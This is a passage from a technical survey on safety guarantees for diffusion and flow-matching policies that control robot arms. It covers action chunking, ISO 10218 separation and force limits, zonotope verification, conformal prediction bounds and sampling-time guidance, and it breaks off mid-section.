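# Safety guarantees for generative policies that control physical robots

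## How generative robot policies choose actions, and what a safety guarantee has to state

A generative policy is a robot controller that samples actions from a learned probability distribution, conditioned on what the robot observes. Engineers usually train one by behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to output similar commands for similar readings. Robots with such controllers fold laundry, bag groceries and assemble cardboard boxes, which are very hard to program by hand.

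A safety guarantee for a robot controlled by a generative policy is a claim that the robot will respect a stated constraint under stated conditions. A conventional factory arm repeats a fixed path, which an engineer can inspect before anyone walks near it. A generative policy instead computes each short stretch of motion as the robot runs, from camera images and a random draw, using a network that nobody can read like a program. Whoever certifies the robot therefore has to know where the randomness enters, how long the robot moves before it takes in new images, and exactly what the guarantee covers.

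### From random noise to an action chunk

The older kind of cloned controller is a regression policy, which outputs one action per observation and is trained to minimise the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one. This works well when each observation has one correct action. But if an obstacle stands in the middle of the table, half the demonstrations might pass it one unit to the left (−1) and half one unit to the right (+1). The output with the smallest squared error is then the average, 0, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle. A generative policy learns the distribution of demonstrated actions and draws one sample from it, so it can pass on the left or the right without averaging the two.

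A diffusion policy does this by learning to remove noise. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, set out the method for robots that work from camera images. Training starts from an action chunk, a short sequence of consecutive actions, taken from the demonstrations. The computer picks a noise level k at random and adds Gaussian noise of that level to the chunk. The network receives the noisy chunk, the level k and the observation O, and learns to output the noise. At run time the policy begins with a chunk of pure noise and repeats one update, with k counting down to zero:

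Aᵏ⁻¹ = α · (Aᵏ − γ · ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + fresh noise)

The k is a label, not a power, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and a fixed schedule sets α, γ and the amount of fresh noise in each round. Each round removes some of the estimated noise, and A⁰ is the chunk that goes to the robot. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels. On the real robot they used a faster sampler, whose 10 rounds took 0.1 seconds in total on a desktop graphics card.

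A flow-matching policy replaces the denoising rounds with a velocity field. For a demonstrated chunk A and a noise sample z, training forms the mixture A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)z, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the demonstrated chunk). The velocity that carries z to A along this line is A − z, and the network learns to predict it from the mixture, τ and the observation. At run time the policy draws a fresh z and follows the predicted velocity v in small steps, the procedure known as Euler integration:

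A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), O, τ)

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took ten steps of δ = 0.1. (They print the training target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own stepping rule. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the form used here.)

The obstacle example shows how the flow avoids outputting the average of the demonstrations. At τ = 0 the best prediction points towards 0, their mean, because pure noise carries no information about which side the sample will end on. As τ grows, the field splits, so a sample that started to the right of 0 ends at +1 and one that started to the left ends at −1. The observation O and the starting noise z together determine the action, which Pan and colleagues write as a deterministic function π(z, O). An investigator who has logged both can in principle recompute the chunk after an accident.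 With the diffusion update above, the log must also include the fresh noise from every round.

Neither kind of policy gives the robot any actions until sampling ends. In *Streaming Flow Policy*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe this process as a trajectory of trajectories, because the computer repeatedly refines a complete chunk and discards every version but the last. Their own variant sends actions to the robot during sampling. The robot executes only the first part of the finished chunk, then takes new images and samples again, which control engineers call receding-horizon execution. Chi and colleagues found that executing about 8 steps before replanning suited most of their tasks, since shorter runs made successive actions less consistent and longer ones made the robot react too slowly.

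Safety depends partly on how long the robot acts on old information. Black and colleagues' π0 outputs 50 actions at a time. Robots that take 50 commands a second execute 25 of them before the next inference, which takes half a second, and the slower arms in their fleet run for 0.8 seconds. During that time the policy uses no new camera images. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second, so even a policy that has learned to avoid people well could hit someone who reached in just after the last image, unless a faster component is monitoring the scene.

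π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Black and colleagues built it from a 3-billion-parameter network already trained on images and text from the web, and added a 300-million-parameter "action expert" that does the flow matching. The whole computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Much of the field has followed this pattern: *ActionCache* (2026) and *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) both describe diffusion or flow matching as common in recent VLAs. It is not universal. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares VLA designs that include flow matching, direct regression, and actions written out one discrete token at a time, much as a language model writes words. An argument about denoising steps does not carry over to the last two,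 so a certifier has to ask which kind of action generator a given VLA contains.

### Why the same observation can produce different motions

The usual argument for generative policies rests on situations like the obstacle, where demonstrators act differently and one image can have several good continuations. For example, the robot may pick up object A or B first, or grasp from the side or from above. Researchers call this multimodality. Chi and colleagues reported that their policy, placed below a T-shaped block it had to push, went around the left or right side about equally often and kept to the side it had chosen. They also found that training was stable and that the method handled long action sequences. Across 15 tasks, they measured an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods.

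Pan and colleagues doubt that multimodality explains the success of generative policies. They compared regression and flow-matching policies with the same network architectures on 28 benchmarks. The two did about equally well on most of them, and the flow policies did better mainly on tasks that demand high precision, such as inserting a part. They also looked for multimodality directly by sampling actions repeatedly at states chosen for their symmetry. The samples formed a single cluster, and on the T-shaped block every sampled motion went to the same side. Averaging 64 samples should often fail if some go left and others right, but it lowered success on that task only from 0.97 to 0.95. They attribute the gains to computing the action in several supervised steps with some noise during training, and a two-step policy with no randomness at run time nearly matched the full flow policies.

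This is good evidence about those benchmarks, and it partly undercuts the 46.9% figure, because the earlier comparisons did not hold architecture fixed. But it does not show that policies never face a real choice. *MARS Policy* (2026) takes the middle view that multimodality matters at a few ambiguous moments of a task and hardly at all in between.

This dispute matters for certification. If random sampling adds little, an engineer could fix z and deploy a deterministic controller, which is easier to test because identical inputs give identical outputs. Pan and colleagues tried z = 0, and performance barely dropped (0.78 against 0.80 on the hardest of their three tasks). But zero is a risky choice. In the obstacle example, symmetry makes the predicted velocity at 0 equal to zero for every τ, so a sample that starts at 0 stays there and the robot drives into the obstacle. Fixing z also doesn't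 remove variation in the observations, which never repeat exactly in a real room.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has to state the constraint, the conditions and assumptions, the time span, and the strength of the claim. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a notation from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. In this notation, a requirement such as "at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds, the distance between tool and hand is at least 0.3 m" becomes one short formula. The formula specifies the constraint and the time span. It doesn't specify how fast the person may move, how good the sensors are, or whether anyone has proved the requirement or only observed the robot satisfying it in a short trial.

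Safety claims come in three levels of strength. A worst-case claim holds for every behaviour that the assumptions allow. A probability bound allows violations up to a stated rate, and its statement must specify what is random, such as the policy's noise, the starting positions of the objects, or the calibration data. A test result describes what happened in a given set of trials. Manganaris and colleagues draw a related distinction between verification, which proves that a system meets its specification, and falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system violate it. Failing to find such an input does not prove that the system meets its specification.

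*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a component that slows or stops an arm along the path its policy has chosen, and makes a worst-case claim about it. In PACS's stricter mode, the constraint is that the arm stands still whenever contact with a person is possible. The claim assumes that the sensors measure the positions of moving objects with a bounded error and delay, that those objects stay within speed and acceleration limits, that the arm follows its planned trajectory to within a bounded error, and that it starts from a safe state. The claim has no time limit, because the system proceeds only when it has verified a stop for the next step as well. It doesn't depend on the quality of the policy, but it no longer holds if a person moves faster than the assumed limit.

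*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), by a different team with the same first author, gives a probability bound for FIPER, an alarm that warns when a robot is about to fail at its task. The team set the alarm's thresholds using a small collection of successful rollouts (a rollout is one complete attempt at a task), so that the chance of an alarm during a new successful rollout stays below a chosen level. The bound covers one rollout and assumes that it comes from the same distribution as the rollouts used to set the thresholds. Because the bound applies only to false alarms and not to failures the alarm misses, it does not limit the chance of an accident.

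In Chi and colleagues' real-robot trial with the T-shaped block, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. This test result measures task success on one table and does not cover any safety constraint.

### Action, motion and outcome

Claims about generative policies also differ in what they cover. Some cover only the sampled action, for example that every position in every chunk lies outside a forbidden box. These are often the easiest to prove, because the proof involves only the network and its sampler. But an action chunk is a list of targets, and the arm has to move between them. Two targets on opposite sides of a pole can both be collision-free while the straight line between them passes through the pole. The motors also follow the targets imperfectly, and someone's hand may have moved into a target position half a second after the policy chose it.

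A claim about the robot's motion has to account for the continuous path, the tracking error, the braking distance and the movements of other things in the room. To make such a claim, PACS first turns the list of targets into a full trajectory with speeds and accelerations.

Even a perfect guarantee about a robot's motion does not ensure that the robot finishes its task. An arm that never moves satisfies nearly any collision constraint. Conversely, a robot can knock over a glass while finishing its task, and an ordinary benchmark can still count the run as a success. A better measure is the safe success rate, the share of rollouts that finish the task without any safety violation. When a paper or brochure describes a policy as "provably safe", the most useful question is usually which of these objects the proof covers.

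### Safe sets, reachable sets and filters

The state of a system is everything needed to predict what it can do next. For a robot arm, this means the positions and speeds of the arm and of anything moving near it. The safe set contains the states that violate no safety constraint. Engineers often describe this set with a function h that is zero or positive inside it and negative outside. For example, h could be the distance between the tool and a person's hand, minus the minimum allowed distance.

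A robot that is in the safe set now may still be unable to avoid leaving it. A tool that is 5 cm from a hand and moving towards it at 1 m/s has touched nobody, but it can no longer stop in time. A guarantee therefore needs forward invariance, which means that a system that starts inside a set never leaves it. This set is usually smaller than the set of states without contact, because it has to exclude states from which contact is unavoidable. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into h, which they define as the smallest distance predicted during a full stop, minus a margin. As a result, h falls below zero before the hand is close.

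The reachable set contains every state a system could be in at a given time, for any allowed start, input and disturbance. If the space the arm could occupy never overlaps the space the person could occupy at the same moment of a planned motion, the two cannot collide during that motion, as long as the limits assumed in the calculation hold. An overlap means only that a collision is possible, so wider limits make the robot more cautious by enlarging these spaces.

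A safety filter is a runtime component that checks a policy's proposed actions and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Much of its appeal for generative policies is that it lets an engineer make claims about the robot's motion without understanding the network. However, each correction can push the robot into an out-of-distribution state, a situation unlike those in the policy's training data, where the policy may sample poor actions.

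### Two constraints for robots near people

Existing standards usually supply the constraint for industrial robots that share space with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for these robots, absorbed an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. Two methods from that specification appear often in research on learned policies.

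Speed and separation monitoring allows no contact while the robot is moving. Sensors outside the robot track the person, a point that Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, make central to their guidance, and the robot has to slow down or stop before the gap becomes too small. The required gap is a sum:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Sₕ is the distance the person can cover while the system reacts and the robot brakes. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in locating the person and the robot (the standard writes Z as two terms).

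*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small arm: a hand speed of up to 0.8 m/s, a robot speed of up to 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s, a stopping time of 0.15 s, C = 0.08 m and Z = 0.04 m. If the arm brakes evenly, the required separation is about 0.35 m. Parma and colleagues assume a hand speed of 1.6 m/s instead, and that change alone raises the separation for the same arm to 0.53 m.

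The rule can also be solved for the fastest permitted speed at a given distance d. With hand speed vₕ, reaction time T, braking rate a and a fixed margin C, the limit is

v = √(vₕ² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − vₕ

Parma and colleagues use T = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and C = 0.25 m. With these values, an arm may approach at 1 m/s only if the person is at least 1.48 m away, and it must have stopped by the time the distance falls to 0.49 m. Reaction time matters as much as braking, and a typical measured value is not enough. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional-safety standards require validated worst-case execution times, including the effects of hardware faults.

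Power and force limiting is for tasks in which the robot and the person will touch, such as handing over an object. It permits contact that stays below limits on force and pressure, which engineers commonly enforce by limiting energy. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* models the robot as a moving mass m₁, the body part as a second mass m₂, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k, and two masses that meet at relative speed v put ½μv² into it, where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). Keeping the force below F therefore means keeping v below F/√(μk). Since v is the relative speed, the tool must move more slowly when a hand is moving towards it.

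The limits depend on the body part, and on whether it can recoil from the blow or is trapped against something such as a table edge. ISO 10218 now lists values for 29 regions of the body. A proof can show that an arm stays below its energy limit, but only empirical evidence can show whether that limit prevents injury. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues noted in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022) that most of the values in ISO/TS 15066 were preliminary and came from unverified data in the literature, and they ran a study with 112 volunteers to obtain better ones. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept the old values.

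### Hazards that resist a formula

The distance and energy constraints above cover collisions, but not a robot that gently and slowly does the wrong thing. One task in Black and colleagues' evaluation is to put a plastic food container in a microwave and close the door. A policy that picked up a metal bowl instead would satisfy both constraints and might start a fire. An arm could also satisfy both while dropping a sponge into a hot frying pan or handing someone a knife blade first.

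A rule such as "never a sponge in the pan" takes only a few symbols to write in the temporal logics that Manganaris and colleagues survey. Applying it is harder, because the logic needs a labelling function, which maps each state of the world to the list of statements that are true in it. For a robot in a kitchen, that function has to work from camera images, so in practice it will be another learned network. Any guarantee built on it depends on its accuracy, and the claim becomes "no sponge in the pan, provided the classifier recognises sponges". The list of forbidden combinations is also open-ended. A certifier can enumerate the ways two bodies collide, but nobody has a comparable inventory of what should not go into a pan. For these hazards, the available evidence is mostly statistical, from trials, and claims of worst-case safety for a household robot are best read as claims about collisions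 unless they say otherwise.

### An illustrative case

A single example makes the methods in the following sections easier to compare. In it, a diffusion policy controls a robot arm that moves ingredients from a counter into a pan while a person works beside it. The numbers are invented, except for the hand speed, which is the one Parma and colleagues assume.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Greatest tool speed | 1 m/s |
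| Braking rate | 5 m/s² |
| Total reaction delay | 0.1 s |
| Position error | 0.05 m |
| Greatest speed of the approaching hand | 1.6 m/s |

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the tool and hand move straight towards each other. The delay runs from when the hand starts moving to when the brakes begin to act, and the tool may keep moving at full speed throughout. This delay comes from the monitoring and braking system, which runs independently of the policy's slower replanning. The position error covers the robot and the person together, with no separate allowance for intrusion.

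The claim to establish is that the tool never touches the hand while the tool is moving. The claim does not cover what ends up in the pan. It should hold in the worst case for as long as the arm is switched on, for any chunk the policy may sample and any hand movement up to 1.6 m/s.

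## Verifying the policy network itself

The most direct way to show that a policy never outputs a dangerous chunk is to prove it from the network's weights. A network of any size is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so a computer can calculate limits on its output for a whole set of inputs at once. Researchers have used such calculations to prove that small networks steer simulated aircraft safely. Results for camera-driven robot policies are much weaker, mainly because the calculated limits become too wide to be useful.

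### Enclosing everything a network can output

Verification means proving that no input in a chosen set, such as all joint positions within 1° of a measured one, leads to an output in a specified unsafe set. Exact methods work through every case the network can be in, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that their worst-case computing time grows exponentially with network size. For larger networks, engineers instead compute an enclosure, a simple shape guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from those inputs. If the enclosure contains no unsafe output, the proof is complete. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the unsafe outputs in the enclosure.

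A common choice of shape is the zonotope, which according to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) offers a good trade-off between efficiency and expressiveness. A zonotope has a centre c and a matrix G, and it contains all the points

c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1.

The columns of G are the zonotope's generators, and its half-width in any coordinate is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of G. Two coordinates that depend on the same entry of β vary together, and representing them as separate intervals would lose this dependence.

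An affine layer, which computes Wx + b, moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the matrix to WG, without any error. The errors come from nonlinear layers, of which the simplest is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose its input x lies between l and u. If both limits are positive, the output is x, and if both are negative, it is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the function has a corner inside the interval, and the verifier encloses it in a band around a sloping line:

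ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μβ′, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

Here β′ is a new variable between −1 and 1, so each ReLU with a corner in its interval adds a generator.

One example is the step x − 0.5·ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. It has the same form as an Euler step in a flow-matching policy, where the current sample also appears twice, once by itself and once inside the velocity network. The step leaves negative values unchanged and halves positive ones, so the true output range is [−1, 0.5]. With l = −1 and u = 1, the formulas give λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and the enclosure of the ReLU is 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β′. Subtracting half of that from x leaves 0.75x − 0.125 − 0.125β′, which ranges over [−1, 0.75], slightly wider than the true range but still useful.

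The result is worse if the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as independent. Adding the interval [−1, 1] for x to [−0.5, 0.25] for the second term gives [−1.5, 1.25], which includes impossible cases in which x is 1 in one place and −1 in the other.

### Why repeated steps and camera images make enclosures useless

Generative policies repeat a step like this many times, and each enclosure becomes the input set of the next step.

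| Calculation | Range after 1 step | Range after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.001] |
| Zonotope, occurrences of x linked | [−1, 0.75] | [−1, 0.20] |
| Occurrences treated as independent | [−1.5, 1.25] | [−21, 13] |

After ten steps, the enclosure computed without linking the variable's occurrences is about 34 times as wide as the true range. Linking them limits the widening in this example, but the example has only one variable, and its true range shrinks at every step. In a real policy, each layer multiplies the errors of the previous layers by its weights and spreads them over hundreds of neurons. As the neurons' intervals widen, more of them include zero, where the ReLU bends, and each of those adds an error of its own. π0 takes ten steps, so the enclosure would have to pass through its 300-million-parameter action expert ten times.

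Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) measured this growth on small networks in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. They divided the size of the zonotope enclosure by the size of the output range they found through sampling. The ratio rose from 1.08 with two layers to 1.38 with eight. On another test function, it was 1.65 with two inputs, 1.77 with 20 and about 360 with 100. When they applied an eight-layer network repeatedly to predict the water levels in a set of tanks, the zonotope enclosure diverged.

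A vision encoder makes the network much deeper and gives it far more inputs. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. It is also hard to specify which images the proof should cover. An engineer can easily write down a range of joint angles, but no simple range of pixel values describes every picture a camera might take of a kitchen.

Splitting the input set gives tighter enclosures. In the example, splitting at zero gives the intervals [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Neither has the corner in its interior, so both enclosures are exact. But splitting each of 32 inputs once produces over four billion pieces.

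Another option is to choose a network whose range of outputs is easy to enclose. Fingerhut and colleagues build theirs as the difference of two networks that can only increase when their inputs increase. The output is therefore never lower than the first network's value at the bottom corner of the input set minus the second's value at the top corner, and the upper limit uses the opposite corners. Computing both limits takes two ordinary evaluations of the network, whatever its depth. They also penalise the size of the enclosure during training, because the same function can be split into two increasing parts in many ways, and some give smaller enclosures than others. On an eight-layer network for a simple test function, the enclosure was 5% larger than the sampled range, compared with 44% for zonotopes. The tests were small regression problems, and nobody has yet shown that such a restricted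 network can control a robot arm from images.

### Earlier proofs for small controllers

Each action a vehicle takes changes the network's next input, so checking one output at a time cannot prove that the vehicle stays safe. A closed-loop proof combines the network's enclosure with a model of how the vehicle moves. The early successful proofs were for networks with only a few inputs.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) found a way to verify a controller that uses camera images. Their controller steered a simulated Cessna along a runway at 5 m/s, using greyscale images of just 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a second network to produce a plausible runway image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values for other variation, such as the position of the centreline dashes.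 Joining the two networks gave a single network with four inputs that was small enough to verify.

They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a zonotope method with repeated splitting to find the smallest and largest steering angles, and the motion model to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. From these transitions, they proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10° comes close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate. They left other weather and times of day for future work, and the proof would not cover a parked vehicle on the runway either.

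When disturbances are random, a worst-case analysis can condemn a system for an extremely unlikely accident. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead bounded the probability of a near mid-air collision for aircraft that follow a network's advice to climb or descend. The networks had four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. A verifier found the set A(c) of all advice the network could give in each cell c, and the team then computed

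P(c) = the largest value, over advice a in A(c), of Σ T(c′ | c, a) · P(c′)

where T is the probability of moving to cell c′, and P is 1 in cells where the aircraft are too close. This technique, probabilistic model checking, also assigned each random outcome to the most dangerous cell it could reach, so the result can only overstate the risk. With 40 seconds left before the aircraft lost their horizontal separation, the bound was 0.0605 for the worst starting state. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and the team noted that it would not scale to images.

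Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, computed similar upper bounds for a simulated robot with linear motion and Gaussian disturbances. All these results depend on the motion model and on the verifier being free of errors, and some published verifiers have had errors.

### Enclosing only the last part of a camera-driven policy

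Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, study how much a policy's actions can change when a fixed camera has shifted slightly, for instance because its mount has warmed up. The shift changes the image even though the robot and the scene are unchanged. Their approach avoids propagating sets through the vision encoder.

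The policy passes images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera through an encoder with frozen weights. A linear layer compresses the resulting 1,024 features to 32 numbers, and the enclosure begins at these numbers. The rest of the policy also receives the robot's own state and a code for the task, and it outputs a chunk of ten actions with seven values each. To make this part suitable for zonotopes, the team replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs and its input-dependent normalisation with a kind that becomes a fixed affine map after training. They also used a single flow step.

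Next they measured how much a camera shift changes the 32 numbers. They calibrated a limit of 0.240 on the largest change, at the 95% level, using 180 recorded states and shifts of up to 1° and 1 mm. The input set is therefore a box that extends 0.240 on each side of each of the original 32 numbers. In the flow step, they kept the two occurrences of the sample linked, as in the example above.

An ordinary policy gives a very loose enclosure even for this small box, so they also use set-based training, which makes the width of the enclosure part of the training objective:

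loss = imitation loss + w · max(0, enclosure width − target width)

The weight w rises when the width is above the target and falls when it is below. This teaches the network to imitate the demonstrations while keeping its outputs close together over the whole box. The compression to 32 numbers was necessary. With the same training on all 1,024 features, the best policy succeeded in only about half of its attempts, and policies with tighter targets never succeeded.

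The zonotope calculation covers every point in the box, but nobody has proved that every small camera shift stays inside it. In the later tests, the box contained the changes for 76% to 100% of starting positions, depending on the training run. Huang and colleagues therefore base their main guarantee on measured deviations.

### Split conformal prediction

The guarantee uses split conformal prediction, a general method for turning a sample of measurements into a limit for the next one. Here, each measurement is the score of one case, which combines one starting position of the task with one random camera shift. The score is the largest change that the shift causes in any movement command over 16 recorded states for that start.

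An engineer computes the scores of n calibration cases that played no part in training, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the score at rank

k = (n + 1) × coverage level, rounded up.

With 200 scores and a level of 99%, this is 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, so the limit is the 199th smallest score, or the second largest. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 199th calibration score is at least 199/201, or just over 99%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how the network works.

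A 99% limit requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a 99.9% limit requires at least 999, because with fewer cases the rank given by the formula exceeds the number of scores.

### What the experiment found

Huang and colleagues tested the method in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their main experiment used the task of putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. They trained policies in four ways, three times each. They used 200 starts for calibration and another 100 to check the result. For each start, they randomly rotated the fixed camera by up to 1° about each axis and moved it by up to 1 mm along each axis.

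Besides ordinary imitation and set-based training, they tried two common ways of making networks robust. Consistency training penalises differences between the policy's actions on the original and shifted images. Adversarial training searches the box for the point that changes the action most, and penalises that change. They also ran a stronger adversarial search on the trained policies to measure how far each enclosure exceeded the worst change the search found.

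| Training method | 99% limit on action deviation (median of three runs) | Enclosure width relative to strongest attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.191 | 933 times |
| Consistency | 0.201 | 935 times |
| Adversarial | 0.138 | 1,224 times |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 16 times |

Set-based training gave the smallest limit in every run, and the limits held in 99% to 100% of cases on the 100 test starts. It improved the enclosure much more than it improved measured behaviour. In one run, the strongest attack changed a command by about 0.1 on average, while the enclosure allowed a change of 1.7, about 16 times as much. The true worst case could be anywhere in between. The set-based enclosure is the most informative of the four, but it is too loose to serve as the safety limit.

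The results on the other tasks were weaker. Huang and colleagues counted a policy as capable if it succeeded in at least 85% of attempts both with and without camera shifts. In a separate comparison on all ten tasks, with one training run per method, set-based training produced a capable policy on three tasks, and ordinary training with altered images did so on one. The typical limit was about half as large with set-based training, but the success rate also fell sharply on some tasks, for instance from 60% to 30% on one that involves putting two items in a basket. On the drawer task, the limit was slightly larger with set-based training this time. A small deviation is useful only if the policy can still do the task, since a policy that ignored its camera completely would have a deviation of zero.

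### What 99% coverage leaves out

The 99% coverage is marginal, meaning that it is an average over all starting positions, camera shifts and possible calibration samples. It may not hold for each kind of start. If one start in a hundred has the bowl at the edge of the table, the policy could exceed the limit on every one of those starts and still have 99% coverage overall. The guarantee also doesn't bound how far the policy exceeds the limit in the remaining 1% of cases.

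An engineer also has just one calibration sample, which may be unrepresentative. With 200 independent cases, there is about a 9% chance that the true coverage of the resulting limit is below 98%. More cases reduce this risk.

The guarantee's largest assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases. It does not cover a camera knocked 5° out of position or a different kitchen. Even within 1°, real cameras may not shift the way the simulated ones did, with every direction and size of shift equally likely. The 16 states for each start came from recordings of two reference policies, so the score does not include differences that accumulate in use, when an altered action takes the robot to a slightly different place and the next action may differ more.

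### Does this policy sample any noise?

This policy draws no random noise, which limits how far the result applies to generative policies in general. It is a version of *VITA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), whose flow starts from the image features instead of a random draw. In Huang and colleagues' version, the flow starts from an affine function of the 32 numbers, the robot's state and the task code, so identical inputs give the same chunk. The only random quantities in their guarantee are the starting position and the camera shift.

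A guarantee for a policy that does sample would also have to cover the noise, as in the kitchen example, where it must hold for "any chunk the policy may sample". For chunks of this size, that adds 70 noise values to the input set. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the proof would have to cut it off, and a box containing 99% of draws would extend to about ±3.8 in each of the 70 directions. An engineer could fix the noise instead, as Pan and colleagues did in their experiments, but this gives up the variety that sampling is supposed to provide.

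### From action deviation to collisions

A bound on action deviation compares the policy's actions only with its own actions under a different input, so even a perfect bound would not limit collisions. In the kitchen example, suppose the policy sends the tool towards the person's hand when the camera is exactly in place. If the policy produces the same chunk when the camera is shifted, the deviation is zero and the tool still hits the hand.

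To turn a limit on deviation into a guarantee against collisions, an engineer would first have to prove that the original motion keeps a certain distance from everything, and then show that the deviation cannot exceed that distance. This means converting command units into metres. If each command is a small displacement, the errors can add up, so ten commands that are each wrong by 2 mm could leave the tool 20 mm from its intended position. The calculation would also need the other information that any claim about motion requires, such as the braking distance, and the network contains none of it. Huang and colleagues' limit also excludes the gripper, so it does not cover a robot that opens its fingers too early and drops a knife.

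### Multi-step diffusion

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to verify a complete multi-step diffusion policy that works from camera images. The closest result is for a much smaller system. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) verifies parts of a diffusion model that plans paths on a two-dimensional map, without a camera. To make this feasible, the researchers used only six denoising steps and removed the fresh noise from each one, so that the starting noise alone determined the path. They wrote the requirements, such as staying away from the walls of a maze for the whole path, as formulas in signal temporal logic.

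The researchers searched for small boxes of starting noise in which every path from the model meets its requirement. They did not prove this for all starting noise, and many paths from the original model failed the requirement. They used a gradient search to find a promising point, then checked a box around it with a half-width of 0.01, using a verifier based on linear bounds. If the check succeeded, they enlarged the box and checked again. A simpler interval-based method gave bounds too loose to use.

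Each check of the diffusion model took about 120 minutes, versus two minutes for a generative model that produces its path in a single pass. The diffusion version of the three-dimensional task, a drone flying between buildings, could not be run because it needed more noise values and more denoising steps. The boxes also cover very little of what the model can do. In the maze task, where the starting noise has 34 values, a box of the initial size contains less than one part in 10⁷⁰ of the noise distribution. After verification, the planner draws its noise only from the verified boxes, so all the paths it outputs meet the requirement, but this excludes nearly all the others it could have produced.

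## Building safety constraints into the sampling process

An engineer who cannot prove that every chunk is safe can instead change the sampler to produce only safe ones. Diffusion and flow matching suit this approach because they build a chunk over many steps, and a program can adjust the unfinished chunk between steps. This requires no retraining, so the constraint can be new, such as an obstacle absent from the demonstrations. Most of this research concerns planners, which are generative models that output a path as a list of waypoints (future positions or states). Much of the testing uses a simulated point moving through a two-dimensional maze. The same techniques apply to a chunk of target positions for an arm.

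### Guidance

The weakest method, guidance, adds a push towards the safe set after each denoising step:

A ← A − s · ∇c(A)

Here c is a cost that grows with the violation, such as how far a waypoint lies inside an obstacle. ∇c is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and s sets the strength of the push. Researchers call the method classifier guidance when the cost comes from a trained classifier, and many also use that name when the cost comes from a formula.

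Guidance does not guarantee safety because the next denoising step can undo its correction. If the network moves a waypoint 3 mm further into an obstacle at every step and guidance moves it 2 mm back, the waypoint ends up inside the obstacle. A larger guidance scale s can move the waypoint out but make the path worse, because the network then has to denoise chunks unlike those in its training data.

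*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance in a maze with two obstacles that were absent from the training data. It measured safety with a function b that is positive outside an obstacle, 0 at its edge and −1 at its centre. Over 100 runs, the lowest value of b for the first obstacle was −0.98 without guidance and −0.79 with it. For the second, it was −0.89 without guidance and −0.98 with it. Guidance also lowered the task score, which rewards time spent near the goal, from 1.60 to 0.38. It did better at keeping a simulated walking robot below a low ceiling, but the robot still exceeded the limit.

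A refinement raises the strength of the push for as long as the violation lasts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, multiply the push by a weight λ and update it at each step:

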